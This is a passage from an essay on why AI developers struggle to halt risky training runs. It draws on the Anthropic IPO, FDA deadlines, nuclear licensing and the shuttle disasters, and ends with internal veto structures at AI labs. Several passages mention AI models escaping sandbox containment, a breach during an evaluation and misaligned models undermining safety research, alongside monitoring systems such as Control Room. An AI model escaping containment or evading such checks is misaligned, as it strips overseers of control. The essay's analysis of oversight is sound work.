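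A company in that position badly needs its revenue to keep growing, but its debts limit its ability to delay by a few weeks less than they might seem to. About $70.7 billion of the commitments fall due within twelve months of 30 September. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (the S-1 is the prospectus an American company files before going public). The share sales add roughly $105 billion after fees. Anthropic could pay for a six-week delay, and it chose to delay for that long days after going public. A halt of a year or more, with customers leaving for newer models elsewhere, would be much more dangerous.

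Anthropic was fairly open with investors about the conflict between safety and sales. It told them that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that capabilities may then "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. It also said that returns on safety spending are unclear and that safety competes with compute and talent for limited funds (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety work.

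Risk sections list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so none of this proves that Anthropic has cut a test short for money. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, thinks the disclosures are more than routine. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, he says that Anthropic wants investors' money for a race towards more autonomous AI even though it concedes that safety may fall behind. Anthropic answers that the market will reward reliable and secure AI. That may be true of failures that customers notice, but they can't see a training run that nearly went wrong inside a sandbox, so they can't choose to pay more to avoid one.

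thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did, and that it was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. Anthropic's decision in November to put off pretraining counts against the first part of that reading, since nobody else had to move first.

Anthropic's shareholders have little formal power to push for speed. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance their interests against its stated mission, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains. Its seven founders also share a special class of stock with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. But investors can still sell their shares, which can lower the share price. That would make raising money more expensive and leave employees with less valuable stock.

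OpenAI has also made promises to investors. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion before new money, and one person familiar with the talks said it had told investors that growth accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra. Once a company has raised money on the strength of its last launch, it has to explain any delay to the next one.

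### Escalation of commitment

People also keep going when future costs don't justify it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and the classic experiment on it is in Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976).

Staw asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company with two struggling divisions. Half of them chose which division should get $10 million of research money, and the others learned that a predecessor had already chosen. Some students then read that the chosen division had since done well, and the rest read that it had done badly. All of them then split another $20 million between the two divisions. The students who had made the first choice and seen it go badly gave the chosen division the most, about $13 million on average, while every other group averaged less than $10 million.

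Sunk costs alone can't explain this, because the company had spent the same $10 million in every version. The result depended on who had made the original decision. Staw interpreted this as self-justification, meaning that people put more into a failing choice to show that it was right in the first place.

Later results are mixed. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek looked for the same bias in marketing decisions in 1993 and did not find it. A 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, found that responsibility for the original decision and the amount already spent both tend to increase commitment. The effect is probably real on average, but not every manager shows it.

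Staw's students heard that a division was doing badly as a business, whereas the head of safety at Larkspur is more likely to report that the model works very well and has become good at escaping containment. The project lead then has no failed investment to rescue, and ordinary ambition is enough to explain why he wants to continue. Escalation is a better explanation when the bad news is about the project's own safety work, such as a hole in the sandbox he approved. He then has a past decision to defend, and the experiment suggests that someone who didn't make that decision would judge the hole more objectively.

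### Launch dates fixed before testing ends

Testing usually comes last, so if the launch date is fixed, every earlier delay shortens it. Suppose Larkspur announces a launch twelve weeks away and plans eight weeks of training and four of testing. If training takes eleven weeks, only one is left for testing. A training overrun of about 38% has cut testing time by 75%, even though no one decided that testing mattered less.

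The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date. One person told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it had not cut corners on its safety process but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, down from months. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That explanation is reasonable for tests that a machine can run overnight, but weaker for problems that a person finds only after weeks of working with a model.

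Anthropic faced a similar choice in February 2025 and chose differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was days from release when senior safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. He was also closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. The testers offered to work through the night and finish in 72 hours. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, Amodei told them, "If you do that, you will not do a good job." The tests took almost a week and showed that the model was less capable than staff had feared. Anthropic released it slightly late, a delay Amodei called "painful".

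The testers, rather than the chief executive, proposed the rush, because they already saw protecting the launch date as their own problem. However, the story comes largely from Amodei, and it ended with permission to release. It shows that he would wait a few days for an answer, which is easier than acting on an unfavorable one.

The evidence for 2026 is more mixed. Anthropic told investors that its revenue depends on new models and that staying at the frontier takes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases, according to Wang and Soni. When releases overlap, delaying one model can hold up the people and processors needed for the next, so there is rarely a quiet month for extending a test. Wang and Soni also report that Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei's September essay on pacing the frontier. The timing isn't evidence that anyone shortened the tests, though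 it looks awkward. A bad test result can still hold up a planned launch. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back a new model that September after it did poorly in safety evaluations.

### What staff stand to gain and what the reviewer can see

Like the launch date, pay gives staff a reason to avoid delay. Anthropic's flotation should make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. An employee with 50,000 shares held about $4.15 million of stock at the offer price, and would lose $415,000 if a postponed release cut the share price by 10%. That prospect can affect how she reads an ambiguous test result even if no manager threatens her, and the same is true of a safety reviewer paid in the same shares.

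Owning shares also gives employees a reason to be careful. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident could bring regulatory intervention and damage its reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, and either would hurt shareholders. Its stock rose on the day it announced the delay. But an employee can be almost certain of benefiting from a launch within weeks, while an incident may never happen, or may happen after she has sold her shares. Bonuses for shipping on time would add to the pressure to launch. A company could instead pay the same bonus whether a review ends in approval or refusal, which would cost little and remove at least one reason to hurry.

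A reviewer with no financial stake would still depend on the project team for information. The team knows which tests it ran and which it dropped, how the logs are organised, and whether an odd result is a bug. At Larkspur, the head of safety learns about the sandbox from the engineers who built it. They may sincerely report a successful escape as "a configuration issue, now fixed", which would give her no reason to ask for the transcript. If she does ask, she will need the same engineers to explain it, and they are rushing to meet the deadline.

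AI systems now add to this dependence. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Anthropic warned investors that misaligned behaviour by those models could undermine that work, and that autonomous work could go faster than human reviewers can follow (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A reviewer may then be reading one model's summary of tests that another model ran on a third. She could check the summary against a sample of the raw records, but the schedule may not leave her time to do so.

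### Object before the compute is committed

Acting on a safety objection costs a developer least before it commits the compute. In January, Larkspur's head of safety is asking the company not to sign a lease. By March, the same objection means asking it to leave 100,000 accelerators without their main job, and by May, with the model on sale, it means asking it to withdraw a product from paying customers. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic telling investors that it may discover abilities only after deployment and then have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense".

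But the head of safety knows least in January, when there may be no model to test. The finding that would justify stopping may not appear until the run is under way. An early review therefore can't replace the later ones, but it can make their findings easier to act on. Before signing, Larkspur could negotiate staged delivery of the processors or the right to sublet them. It could line up other work for the cluster, such as serving customers or running safety experiments, so that a pause in March wastes less of its capacity. It could keep the launch date private until the reviewer has accepted the results. It could also ask the head of safety to list the findings that would justify stopping in January, before there is a cluster to keep busy.

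## What other industries show about stopping a project under way

Other industries offer cases with real money and known outcomes, unlike Larkspur, which is invented, and Staw's experiment, in which students spent imaginary money. In each case, someone had the power to refuse, at least on paper, and how that power worked seems to have mattered more than the money already spent. New York closed a $5.5 billion power station after it was finished but before it opened. NASA refused to delay a launch until the weather was warmer.

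### A reactor built at its owner's risk

American regulators used to license every nuclear plant in two steps. The owner needed a construction permit to build the plant and, often years later, an operating licence to run it.

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC) applied to build a fast breeder reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The design was fairly new and made about 1.2 times as much nuclear fuel as it used. The Atomic Energy Commission, the regulator at the time, issued the construction permit that August. According to Brennan (1961), in *Power Reactor Development Co v. International Union*, the commission did so despite a report from its own safety advisers that was "at best noncommittal" about how safely the reactor would run. Under the permit, PRDC could not operate the reactor until it submitted a final report giving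 reasonable assurance that the reactor would not endanger the public.

Three labour unions argued that the Atomic Energy Commission should have settled the safety question before anyone started building the reactor, and an appeals court agreed. In June 1961 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that a construction permit required only reasonable assurance about the safety of the general type of reactor. The commission could wait to make its definitive safety finding until it licensed the reactor to operate. One of his reasons also applies to AI. Reactors were changing so quickly that a current standard might soon be out of date, and engineers might solve some of the problems during construction.

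The unions also feared that the commission would find it hard to refuse a licence once PRDC had spent a large sum on the reactor. Brennan answered that the commission had no authority to consider the investment when deciding on the licence, and that PRDC was building "at its own risk". Industry witnesses had complained to Congress about this risk, but Congress had left the bill unchanged. Even with a licence, PRDC could raise the reactor to full power only in steps, with a public hearing at each.

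Dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians*, Justice William O. Douglas wrote that once a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". One reason he gave was the wish to salvage the investment, and the other was that no agency wants to be "the architect of a 'white elephant.'" If the commission refused the licence, it would be admitting that it had let PRDC build a useless plant. This is close to the escalation that Staw found, except that the reviewer is the one with a past decision to defend.

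PRDC got its licence, and the reactor, known as Fermi 1, started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The accident doesn't prove Douglas right, because the commission may have granted the licence purely on the evidence. But the commission never had to refuse a licence for the finished plant, so the case can't show whether it would have held PRDC to building "at its own risk".

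### The plant that never opened

Shoreham, a nuclear plant on Long Island, is a better test. Its cost rose from an original estimate of $65 million to nearly $5.5 billion, according to the Long Island Power Authority. Its owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, finished the plant in 1984 and tested it at up to 5% of full power. In February 1989 the company's president and Governor Mario Cuomo agreed that the state would buy the plant for $1 and dismantle it. *Cuomo and Utility Sign Agreement to Dismantle Long Island Reactor* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reported that no other completed American nuclear plant had shut down without ever supplying power to customers.

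So a project can still be stopped after billions have been spent on it. But the federal safety regulator did not stop Shoreham. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission, issued the plant's operating licence six weeks after the deal, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*.

The obstacle was evacuation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, federal rules required a workable emergency plan for the area around each plant. Suffolk County concluded that no plan could get people off Long Island safely, and Cuomo refused to approve the company's plan. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could license a plant based on the owner's emergency plan if local governments would not take part. Douglas would have predicted roughly this change, although the NRC may simply have believed that the plant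 was safe and that the county was obstructing it.

Richard Kessel, who chaired the authority that took over the plant, told the Long Island Press that Shoreham would have operated commercially if the state had not made its deal. The state was able to make that deal because the legislature had set up the authority to take over and decommission the plant, as the American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham* explains, and because the company could recover much of its loss through higher electricity rates under the settlement. Long Island's residents, many of whom had wanted the plant closed, paid for the closure through their bills.

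In 1989, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced a combined licence that settles most safety questions before construction begins. Utilities also had reason to like it, because it reduced the chance of building another plant like Shoreham, which was completed but never entered commercial operation.

### Why late analysis seldom changes a decision

Congress had already tried to make federal agencies analyse their actions in advance through the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA). The law requires an agency to prepare a "detailed statement" on any major action that would significantly affect the environment and on the alternatives to it, according to a Justice Department court brief. Courts have read the law to require agencies to finish the statement before they irreversibly commit resources. Selling an oil lease can count as such a commitment, even if drilling is years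 away.

Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge and later a Supreme Court justice, gave the clearest explanation of why analysis should come before work starts. His opinion in *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989) concerned a cargo terminal that Maine wanted to build on Sears Island, 940 acres of uninhabited land, with a causeway to the mainland. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued that the government's environmental impact statement exaggerated the need for six berths and neglected less harmful options, such as expanding the port across the water. Three federal agencies broadly agreed. The district court still refused to halt the work while it heard the case, reasoning that Maine could remove the causeway later.

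Breyer thought that this ignored how officials behave. He described the problem as the difficulty of stopping a "bureaucratic steam roller". If the Sierra Club won a year later, the court could normally order only a better statement and a fresh decision under NEPA. By then suppliers, workers, future customers and local officials would be counting on the terminal, and the officials reading the new statement would have to consider tearing down something they had just built. The further the work had gone, the less likely the new statement was to change the outcome. The harm was therefore an added risk to the environment, and it arose as soon as the agency decided without the analysis.

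He contrasted NEPA with a law protecting land that native Alaskans use for hunting and fishing. Like NEPA, that law requires an analysis, but it also limits what the agency may do. If the agency takes more land than it needs, a court can order it to change the project at any stage of construction. A late review is less of a problem when the reviewer can impose a different outcome.

The same distinction helps to reconcile Breyer with Brennan. When Brennan allowed construction to start first, he relied on the nuclear law's ban on operating a reactor without a safety finding. Like NEPA, a rule that only requires an AI developer to write and consider a safety analysis has to take effect early, because it has no other way to change the result.

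Breyer was reasoning from experience and gave no figures on how often agencies change their minds. He also did not say that every violation should stop a project, since delay can do more harm than continuing. The appeals court sent the case back, and the district court granted the injunction on 30 May 1989, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989) records. Maine dropped the terminal in the 1990s. The Supreme Court has since made such cases harder to win. In 2008 it required challengers to show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible, and in 2025 it told judges to defer heavily to agencies on what an environmental statement must cover.

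### Drug approvals close to a deadline

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a simpler veto. No company may sell a new drug in the United States until the agency approves it. By the time a company applies, it has paid for years of trials, but the FDA has not put its own money into the drug or promised anyone a launch.

The FDA does, however, set itself target dates for reviews, in return for fees that drug companies have paid towards the cost of reviews since 1992. In 2008 it promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

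Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two co-authors studied whether the FDA's deadlines affected drug safety. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, and checked which ones later had problems, such as a withdrawal from the market or a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Approvals bunched up just before the deadlines, and those drugs were more likely to have these problems. In the original 2008 paper, their odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high, but withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

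The FDA challenged Carpenter's data. He acknowledged mistakes and published a correction, but said the FDA's own records also contained errors. In the revised figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had severe safety problems, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying four of them would change the rate by almost five percentage points. Carpenter stood by his conclusion. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, rejected any link between the deadlines and drug safety.

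Besides data entry, the two sides disagree about whether the deadline caused the safety problems. Difficult applications might both take longer to review and produce riskier drugs, in which case the deadline would not be the cause. One reply is that drugs approved after their deadlines took even longer, so if difficulty were the explanation, they should have done at least as badly. Priority drugs complicate the comparison because they have shorter deadlines and may differ in risk from the start. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and other colleagues left out obvious confounding variables and contained several clear errors. The deadline effect is plausible but has not been established.

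Usefully, a drug stays off the market if the FDA misses its deadline for reviewing it. By contrast, if a rule let a training run start unless the reviewer objected within 30 days, an unfinished review would have the same effect as an approval.

### Engineers who had to prove the danger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings, which stiffen in the cold, sealed the boosters' joints. The engineers did not want to launch below 53°F, the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight, and the overnight forecast was well below freezing. NASA had already postponed the launch several times. Another delay would have been inconvenient, but minor compared with the cost of the programme.

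NASA managers disputed the evidence that Thiokol's engineers gave against launching Challenger. Thiokol's executives left the conference call to confer, overruled their engineers and then recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people aboard died. The presidential commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate NASA, a major customer. It also found that the officials with the final say never heard about the engineers' objection, so they had no reason to veto the launch.

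Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that his side had to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, when normally the people who want to launch have to prove that it is safe. The engineers could not prove it was unsafe, partly because no shuttle had ever launched in such cold. An AI safety team would face the same difficulty if it had to prove that a model larger than any before it would be dangerous.

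NASA repeated the mistake 17 years later. Foam hit Columbia's wing during its launch in January 2003, and managers turned down engineers' requests for images of the damage. Once again, engineers had to show that something was wrong before managers would give them the means to check. Columbia broke up on its way home, killing another seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed schedule pressure and years of scarce resources among the organisational causes. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's view that NASA had come to measure its success by cost savings and punctuality.

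The board wanted to take safety decisions away from the people who ran the shuttle. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said in a report by the journalist Graham Warwick. The board recommended an independent technical authority. According to Spaceflight Now, the authority would set the technical standards, and it alone could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, so that the shuttle programme could not cut its budget.

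Deciding what counts as an anomaly may be the most useful of these powers. Before each accident, NASA had seen the same kind of damage on flights that returned safely, and had gradually come to accept it. Engineers at Larkspur make the same kind of decision when they report a sandbox escape as "a configuration issue."

NASA placed the new authority in its Chief Engineer's office. SpaceRef reports that a group overseeing the return to flight was satisfied that this freed it from the programme's budget and schedule pressures. In June 2006, both the chief engineer and the head of safety declared themselves "no-go" for the next launch because of the risk from foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two men did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight went well. Griffin's decision may have been reasonable,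 and unlike NASA's top officials in 1986, he knew about the objections when he made it. But the reform had still left the final decision with the person responsible for the schedule.

### Leaving the checks to the manufacturer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before any airline can fly it. It has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf, partly for lack of staff and money. In 2019 the head of the agency told the Senate that the FAA would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

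The Boeing 737 MAX showed the weakness of having a manufacturer's employees do checks for the FAA. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down based on data from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change, according to the final report of the House Transportation Committee (2020). The report also cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who did these checks perceived potential undue pressure.

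The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed, killing 189 people. Weeks later, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. China grounded the model within a day and Europe soon followed, but the FAA did not ground it until 13 March. Nearly 400 were in service by then, and the American grounding lasted 20 months.

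The FAA had a full legal veto before and after certification, but it depended on Boeing for the information it needed to use that veto. Once the planes were carrying passengers, the FAA wanted more evidence before acting than regulators abroad did. It had also led the certification, so grounding the planes reflected on its own work.

### Where a veto held

These cases are famous partly because they went wrong or were very expensive, so they cannot show how often projects continue despite safety objections. Many successful refusals go unrecorded, as when a utility drops a reactor after an unpromising first meeting with the regulator. Still, the refusals that held have some things in common.

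A project can be easier to stop when the decision belongs to someone who did not approve it. The officials who blocked the Shoreham nuclear plant did not work for the agency that had licensed its construction, and the first regulators to ground the Boeing 737 MAX had not led its certification. Separate funding also helps, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recognized, but even a reviewer with a secure budget may find it hard to rule against a project she approved a year earlier. An AI developer could have one person approve the start of a training run and another decide whether it continues. The second reviewer would know less about the project, so she would need direct access to its records.

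It also matters which side has to prove its case. The plant needed a workable evacuation plan, so the county did not have to prove that an evacuation would fail. Similarly, a drug stays off the market until the FDA is satisfied. On the night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, the engineers had to make the case for stopping, and they failed because their evidence was weak.

Finally, the refusal has to bind the person who wants to proceed. Cuomo's agreement with the utility and the injunction at Sears Island did so, but NASA's technical authority could not stop Griffin. The later a binding refusal comes, the more is lost. Both stops held, but Maine had hardly begun its terminal, while New York gave up a finished power station. Stopping the power station took years of conflict and a settlement that covered much of the owner's loss.

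### How AI differs

The most obvious difference is speed. The Supreme Court ruled on PRDC's permit almost five years after the commission issued it. Even in the Sears Island case, where the request to halt construction was urgent, the injunction came 172 days after the appeal hearing. Larkspur could finish four six-week RL runs in that time. An ordinary lawsuit would reach a judge after the run had ended, so anyone who wants to stop a run needs the authority to do it at once and argue afterwards.

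AI risks are also harder to measure than the risks in these industries. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, points out that nuclear regulators can quantify a limited set of accidents, those that damage the reactor core, and that the FDA tests drugs against health indicators chosen in advance. The risks from AI are much broader, ranging from help with biological weapons to loss of human control. At the time, Karnofsky could find no case studies of AI-assisted weapons incidents and no statistics for estimating how often they might occur. The escapes of 2026 have since provided some evidence about containment, but a handful of incidents is still far too few to estimate a failure rate, especially when the models keep changing.

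AI also has no settled safety standard. The NRC could move its safety finding ahead of construction because engineers had decades of experience with similar reactors. Karnofsky thinks AI risk management could likewise take decades to mature, and he considers it unrealistic to halt development until then or to leave it unregulated. He recommends that companies adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them, much as they do with their products. This approach suits the companies, and Karnofsky joined one of them, Anthropic, shortly afterwards.

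Under that approach, the companies would keep control of the rules that bind them. The nuclear case suggests a way to avoid this. Brennan accepted that safety standards would change while PRDC was building, but PRDC did not get to decide when it had met them. A rule for AI could likewise let someone outside the project decide when a company has met the standards, even if the tests change often.

AI developers can stop partway more easily than the owners of Shoreham could, because a paused run can be resumed from a checkpoint, while a half-built reactor has no other use. That makes PRDC's step-by-step increase in power a more promising model for AI than a single approval at the start. If the reviewer has to agree before each further stage of training, the developer loses only some time and perhaps the latest stage's work when the reviewer refuses.

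## Review and veto inside the company

In November 2026, OpenAI divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and said that a model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. OpenAI's own staff approve each step. The owners of the Fermi 1 nuclear reactor also needed approval each time they raised its power, but theirs had to come from the regulator.

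### The path of a decision at OpenAI

During research, the model trains and works in a sandbox with no live internet access. OpenAI controls research this tightly for several reasons, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These models haven't finished the safety training and reviews required for release. Researchers sometimes use them on a much larger scale than customers do, as when OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Models in training also take huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually.

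Internal deployment takes the model out of the sandbox and gives it access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Before that happens, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitorability. Some tests look for a particular failure, such as bypassing a security restriction, while others replay records of real programming work to see how the model tends to behave. For Astra, OpenAI made an alignment evaluation mandatory before wider internal use. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and reviews the alerts the model triggered during internal use. Outside testers also examine the most capable models.

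These reviews happen between stages, so the first one comes after much of the training is over. Within the research stage, OpenAI relies on Control Room, the system that requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the model because researchers change their own job code too often for a safeguard there to be reliable. If Control Room fails, that software refuses every request. But Control Room can only confirm that somebody approved a safety case, not that the case was good. It also probably wouldn't cover pretraining, because the model doesn't act as an agent during that stage.

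OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team of the company's own safety leaders from different departments, reviews dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. The company's leadership then makes the final decision. In the November post, OpenAI commits to even less, saying only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

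The September guidelines would give more people a veto by letting each senior leader who reviews a run's safety case stop the run. That is a stronger power than the Safety Advisory Group has, but some of those leaders may also be responsible for the launch date. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident, and the advisory group does have the final say if people disagree about publishing it, 日本時事新聞 reports.

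Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. If it accepts the risk, it must record its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. This comes close to the list of stopping conditions that a good safety case needs. However, the framework covers externally deployed models, and internal ones only in some cases, so a training run could go ahead without such a record.

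### What the attorneys general required

The Safety and Security Committee is above the leadership and belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Some of the committee's powers come from an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. When OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, they could have gone to court to protect the charity's assets, but they agreed not to oppose the change, on several conditions.

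The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Those directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security matters. The committee can require OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards and halt a release even if it falls within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings.

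On paper, this is probably the strongest internal veto at any frontier developer. The committee can act without the chief executive's agreement and without showing that anyone broke company policy. The conditions specifically mention halting a release, however, and although the committee also oversees development, its power to review a training run may not include the power to stop one. The Foundation's independence was also limited, because at the restructuring Altman and every other Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

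The *Frontier Governance Framework* is more specific about rule changes than about individual models. Material updates go to the committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, which oversees these risks for European purposes. OpenAI then has 30 days to publish the changes and its reasons for them.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He blamed an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The breach happened during an evaluation inside the company, where a power to halt releases was of little use.

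### Anthropic's officer and its Trust

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, which the company has since rewritten, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer must both approve a new model's deployment. The officer's job is to make sure that Anthropic follows the policy. Before they decide, staff test the model and write a report on its capabilities. If staff can't show that the model is safely below a threshold for dangerous capabilities, they write a second report on the safeguards. Anthropic notifies its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but neither votes on the model.

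The second signature gives the responsible scaling officer a real veto, but he is not very independent. Jared Kaplan, who took the role in October 2024, is one of Anthropic's founders and its chief science officer. He understands the models well and doesn't have to rely on summaries, which is a large advantage. But he also reviews work he helped to lead, which puts him in the same position as the students in Staw's experiment who had made the first investment themselves. As a founder, he also owns a great deal of Anthropic stock.

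The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent but slower to act. Its trustees own no Anthropic shares, serve one-year terms and elect their successors. They appoint some of the company's directors, and Anthropic designed the arrangement so that they would eventually appoint most of the board. The trustees cannot stop the release of a model they think is too dangerous. They can only choose directors who might act differently next time or replace the chief executive.

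The flotation probably affects the pressure on these people more than their formal powers. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies and counts all votes, neither the outside investors nor the founders, with their 50.1%, can change the terms alone. But the founders could still do so by making a deal with a few large investors.

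### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in 2025, staff write a safety case if a model comes close to a dangerous level of capability. Google can release the model generally only after a company body such as the AGI Safety Council approves the safety case. This is a stronger rule than OpenAI's, under which the Safety Advisory Group only makes a recommendation. The framework is weaker on training, where development may be put on hold if there are no adequate safeguards but doesn't have to be. It also doesn't give the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, a vote on individual models.

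Meta's framework of February 2025 appears stricter about training because it commits the company to stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophe if Meta cannot reduce the risk enough. But Meta's senior leaders decide whether a model fits that description, and they are the people the rule is meant to restrain. xAI's framework of August 2025 makes "risk owners" inside the company responsible for reducing particular risks, but that responsibility doesn't necessarily include the power to stop a project. METR lists internal and external oversight among the common elements of company policies, but oversight doesn't have to include that power either.

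### When internal review failed

OpenAI and Microsoft used to have a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major models before either company released them. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in 2024 and said the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout after it found out.

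Microsoft first told the newspaper that the test had not used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand. It maintained that a predecessor of the board had approved the public launch in early 2023. On either account, the board had formal veto power but couldn't see what Microsoft was running.

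OpenAI's directors also learned of the Indian test late. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that an employee told Helen Toner, then a director, about it after a long board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. Altman had also told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one.

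On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They clearly had the legal power to do it. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The crisis also put at risk a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

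OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to the company's summary, the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so it couldn't tell how well they were working. In neither account was the board trying to veto an unsafe model. Both accounts could be true, since a board that can't trust what it's told about safety has lost much of its ability to oversee it.

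The directors gave employees little reason to side with them. They announced a conclusion about Altman's honesty without the evidence behind it, and their only remedy was to remove him. They might have had more support for a smaller step, such as delaying one product until they received its missing approvals.

Most lapses are less dramatic. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not fully followed its own policy, for instance by finishing a set of evaluations three days late. It said that these lapses posed little risk, which seems right. Reporting them was still useful, because outsiders would probably never find a breach like a three-day delay.

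### Five tests of a veto

These cases suggest five things to check before relying on an internal veto.

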